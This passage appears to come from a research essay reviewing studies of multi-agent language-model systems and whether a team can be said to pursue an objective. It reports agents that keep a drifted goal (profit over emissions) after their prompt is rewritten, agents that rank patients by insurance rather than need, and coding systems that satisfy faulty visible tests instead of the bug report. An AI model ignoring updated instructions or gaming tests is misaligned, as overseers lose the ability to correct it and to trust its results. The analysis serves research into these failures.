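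This is similar to replacing the executor in a repair system but keeping the log. An observer who had tested the new executor only on fresh runs would have predicted no drift. Predicting what it does after a takeover also requires the transcript. Part of the old behavior survived the change of model, which gives some support to treating the conversation, rather than the model, as the thing with an objective. But GPT-5.1's recovery shows that the model matters too.

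In another experiment, Menon and colleagues kept the same model but, after it had pursued profit for 15 steps, rewrote its system prompt to call for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was good at switching. The models nearly always followed one goal or the other completely, so a single objective described almost every run well, but it wasn't always the one in the current prompt.

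The takeover experiment started from a single drifted run, and the models faced only two possible goals. In a second environment, where agents ranked emergency patients by insurance status rather than medical need, most models recovered much better from an inherited run. The researchers suggest this task was simpler. How far an objective carries over from one agent to the next therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the transcript and the model.

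### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system pursues the wrong objective, we'd expect its errors to go in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program and its collaborators, split errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The study calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

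For example, suppose two repair systems each pass an average of four out of five tests. One always fails the same test, while the other fails each test at random 20% of the time.

| System | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using questions about science, general knowledge and safety, as well as real software bugs. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the attempts at the same question or bug into a longer and a shorter half, the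 longer half was much more incoherent, although both halves were about equally successful.

More capable models weren't reliably more coherent. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were at least as inconsistent. Small networks were also trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

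These results make it less likely that a typical failure comes from steadily pursuing a wrong goal. However, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They expect bias to dominate where the training objective is badly specified, as when a coding model is rewarded for passing faulty tests.

Whether a system's errors are consistent doesn't reliably show whether it has an objective. An executor that can't handle a certain programming technique will fail consistently without aiming to fail. A system whose objective is the critic's approval may return very different code each time, so its results will look inconsistent if we measure which tests pass but consistent if we measure approval.

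Error-incoherence can mislead when we compare a whole system with one of its components, because it can rise as the system becomes more reliable. For a single test that a system passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. In the first example of a critic, filtering raised the share of correct code from 50% to 75%. The error fell from 0.50 to 0.25 and the variance from 0.25 to 0.19, but the error-incoherence rose from 50% to 75%. The loop is more reliable than its executor but scores as more incoherent, because the consistent part of its error shrank by a larger proportion than the variance.

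Combining attempts can reduce the inconsistent part of a model's error. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A repair system can do something similar because its controller can discard a draft and start again. But an agent often can't undo its mistakes when it sends emails or spends money.

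### Information that only the group carries

The experiments above concern one model at a time. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. If all ten raise their guesses by 5, the sum rises by 50 and may overshoot, so the agents do better if they react differently from each other.

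Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. Suppose the planner and executor that have to agree on a library's interface each choose one at random. Knowing one choice tells us nothing about whether the code will work, and knowing both settles it. One of Riedl's tests measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts what each agent's guess predicts separately:

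S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. If S is positive, the group's error carries information about the future that the agents' separate contributions don't account for. Overlap between the agents lowers S, so S can be negative even when there is some synergy.

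The experiment compared three prompts, each with 200 groups. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a job, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Average synergy was above zero under all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the first significance test at the 5% level, which is no more than we'd expect by chance. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from the groups taken together, and the test can't show which individual groups have it.

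The third prompt changed how the agents worked together. With it, the guesses of three agents at a time predicted the group's next error, while with the other two prompts they predicted practically nothing. Agents also settled into more distinct roles. Yet success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better.

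So we couldn't have told the more coordinated groups from the others by their success alone. Coordination isn't evidence of a shared objective either. In the library example, the planner and executor have perfect synergy but choose at random, and their code works only half the time. Riedl's measures don't include a utility function, so they can't show which objective a coordinated group pursues. We could test whether a group pursues the hidden target by changing the target midway and checking whether the group's sum follows it.

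Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 agents gave broadly similar results, while groups of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting in both directions. All of this evidence comes from one guessing game that had no planner or critic.

### Fixed roles and self-chosen roles

Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared ways of organizing teams of 4 to 256 agents, using eight models and more than 25,000 runs. In the centralized arrangement, one agent analyzed the task and assigned roles to the others, much like a planner. In the sequential arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, read everything earlier agents had produced, and chose their own roles or decided not to take part.

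On tasks with several phases, teams of 16 agents did better in the sequential arrangement for all three models tested. Another language model scored the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Model | Agents choose their roles in sequence | One agent assigns roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

These two arrangements differ in more than who chooses the roles. In the centralized one, agents also work in parallel and don't receive each other's finished work. In a separate comparison with eight agents, switching from fixed to freely chosen roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519.

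Agents that chose their own roles rarely kept them. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names across the experiments. An observer who inferred each agent's objective from its role would have to start again with every task, while the team's assigned mission would remain a usable description. In such cases, ascribing one objective to the team could be more useful than ascribing one to each agent.

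The scores don't show that the teams had such an objective, though. We would expect the same scores whether the teams were trying to carry out the mission or to produce text that the judge rates highly, and Dochkina acknowledges that the judges may favor long answers. The tasks were also synthetic. The hardest ones required agents to balance conflicting interests and had no single correct answer, so a low score on them doesn't clearly show that a team failed to pursue a particular end.

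Dochkina also disrupted teams of 32 agents by removing an agent at random, removing a well-connected one, or giving a quarter of the agents a different model. Quality recovered within one round each time. But in a related series of experiments, teams of 8 did as well as teams of 64, so we wouldn't expect losing one agent out of 32 to matter much. Recovery also shows only that the results were as good as before. The disrupted team might still have made different choices where the mission allowed it.

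### Which failures would an objective have predicted?

Failures could be more informative than successes if they show what a system does instead of its task. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They distinguished 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which concern the system's design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. Experts developed these categories from 150 runs and agreed closely with one another. The full dataset covers more than 1,600 runs.

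We can compare some of the common failures with the objective "complete the user's task":

| Failure | Share of failures | Relation to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating completed steps | 15.7% | Not predicted, since repetition doesn't help |
| Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% | Not predicted |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Contradicts it, but may fit another objective |
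| Approving a faulty result | 9.1% | Compatible if the critic lacks skill or information |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Contradicts it, but may fit another objective |
| Not asking about an unclear task | 6.8% | Compatible if the system thinks it understood |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Compatible if the system believes it has finished |

Sorting the failures this way takes some judgment, because Cemri and colleagues labeled what went wrong and didn't test predictions from objectives. The two largest categories, together 29% of failures, would surprise anyone who expected the system to rationally pursue a goal about the finished work, whatever that goal was. Another 22% are compatible with the objective only if we assume the system also had a false belief or lacked a skill, and we could have predicted these failures only if we had known that in advance.

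Disobeying the specification and drifting from the task are the best places to look for a rival objective. If a system always disobeys in order to satisfy a wrong test, "the visible tests pass" could explain its behavior, but no such objective helps if it disobeys in a different way each time. The labels don't record which way a system disobeys or drifts, so the shares alone can't show whether it has a rival objective.

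We could have predicted other failures better from a description of the code. *MASLab* (2025) examined one team framework, AgentVerse, running on a small Qwen model. On two of the three benchmarks, more than half of the failures occurred because a model's output had the wrong format, so the system never produced a final answer. The models may have been working toward the right answer, but to predict the result we'd have to know which format the controller accepts and how often the model fails to produce it.

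*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that designers may be able to predict likely kinds of failure from a team's configuration alone. In one case, later stages of a pipeline never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the team settled on a confident probability. In another, agents that criticized one another abandoned a correct minority view. These are only a few case studies, but they illustrate an alternative to predicting a team's behavior from an attributed objective. If the failure can be predicted from the fact that each stage accepts the previous stage's output without checking it, adding that the team wants an accurate forecast doesn't improve the prediction.

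Studying only failures also leaves out the evidence from successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification, covers only runs with wrong answers and acknowledges that it may miss problems in correct ones. A team could ignore a critic's advice just as often when it succeeds as when it fails. To test an ascribed objective, we need to check its predictions against all runs, including those where the system reached the right answer for reasons that wouldn't hold in a new situation.

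### Changing one component and checking the objective

None of these studies replaces, removes or re-prompts a planner or critic and then checks whether the whole system still pursues the same end. Menon and colleagues come closest, but their takeovers involve one agent at a time. Dochkina changes the members of real teams but measures only quality. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev, a system modeled on a software company, by giving its CEO agent the final say. Task success rose by 9.4%, which could mean either that the system's objective changed or that it became better at pursuing the old one.

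The tools for such an experiment exist. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes earlier work that replays runs with one step altered, or deliberately inserts errors, to find out which agent caused a failure. These methods are useful because a small error can spread through several rounds until its origin is hard to find, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*. Researchers could use the same replays to compare objectives if they record what the system does, not only whether it succeeds.

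Suppose we give a repair system 100 bugs, each with one visible test that contradicts the bug report, and then replace its executor. These invented results show two ways in which the same drop in success could come about:

| System | Code follows the report | Code follows the wrong test | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original executor | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Replacement A | 30 | 3 | 67 |
| Replacement B | 30 | 55 | 15 |

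Both replacements cut the system's success rate, measured by how often it follows the report, from 60% to 30%. With replacement A, the system is less capable but still follows the report about ten times as often as it follows the wrong test, so "the bug is fixed" remains a good description of its objective. With replacement B, the system produces usable code more often than before, but most of that code satisfies the wrong test. "The visible tests pass" is therefore now the better prediction, even though the planner, the critic and all the prompts are the same.
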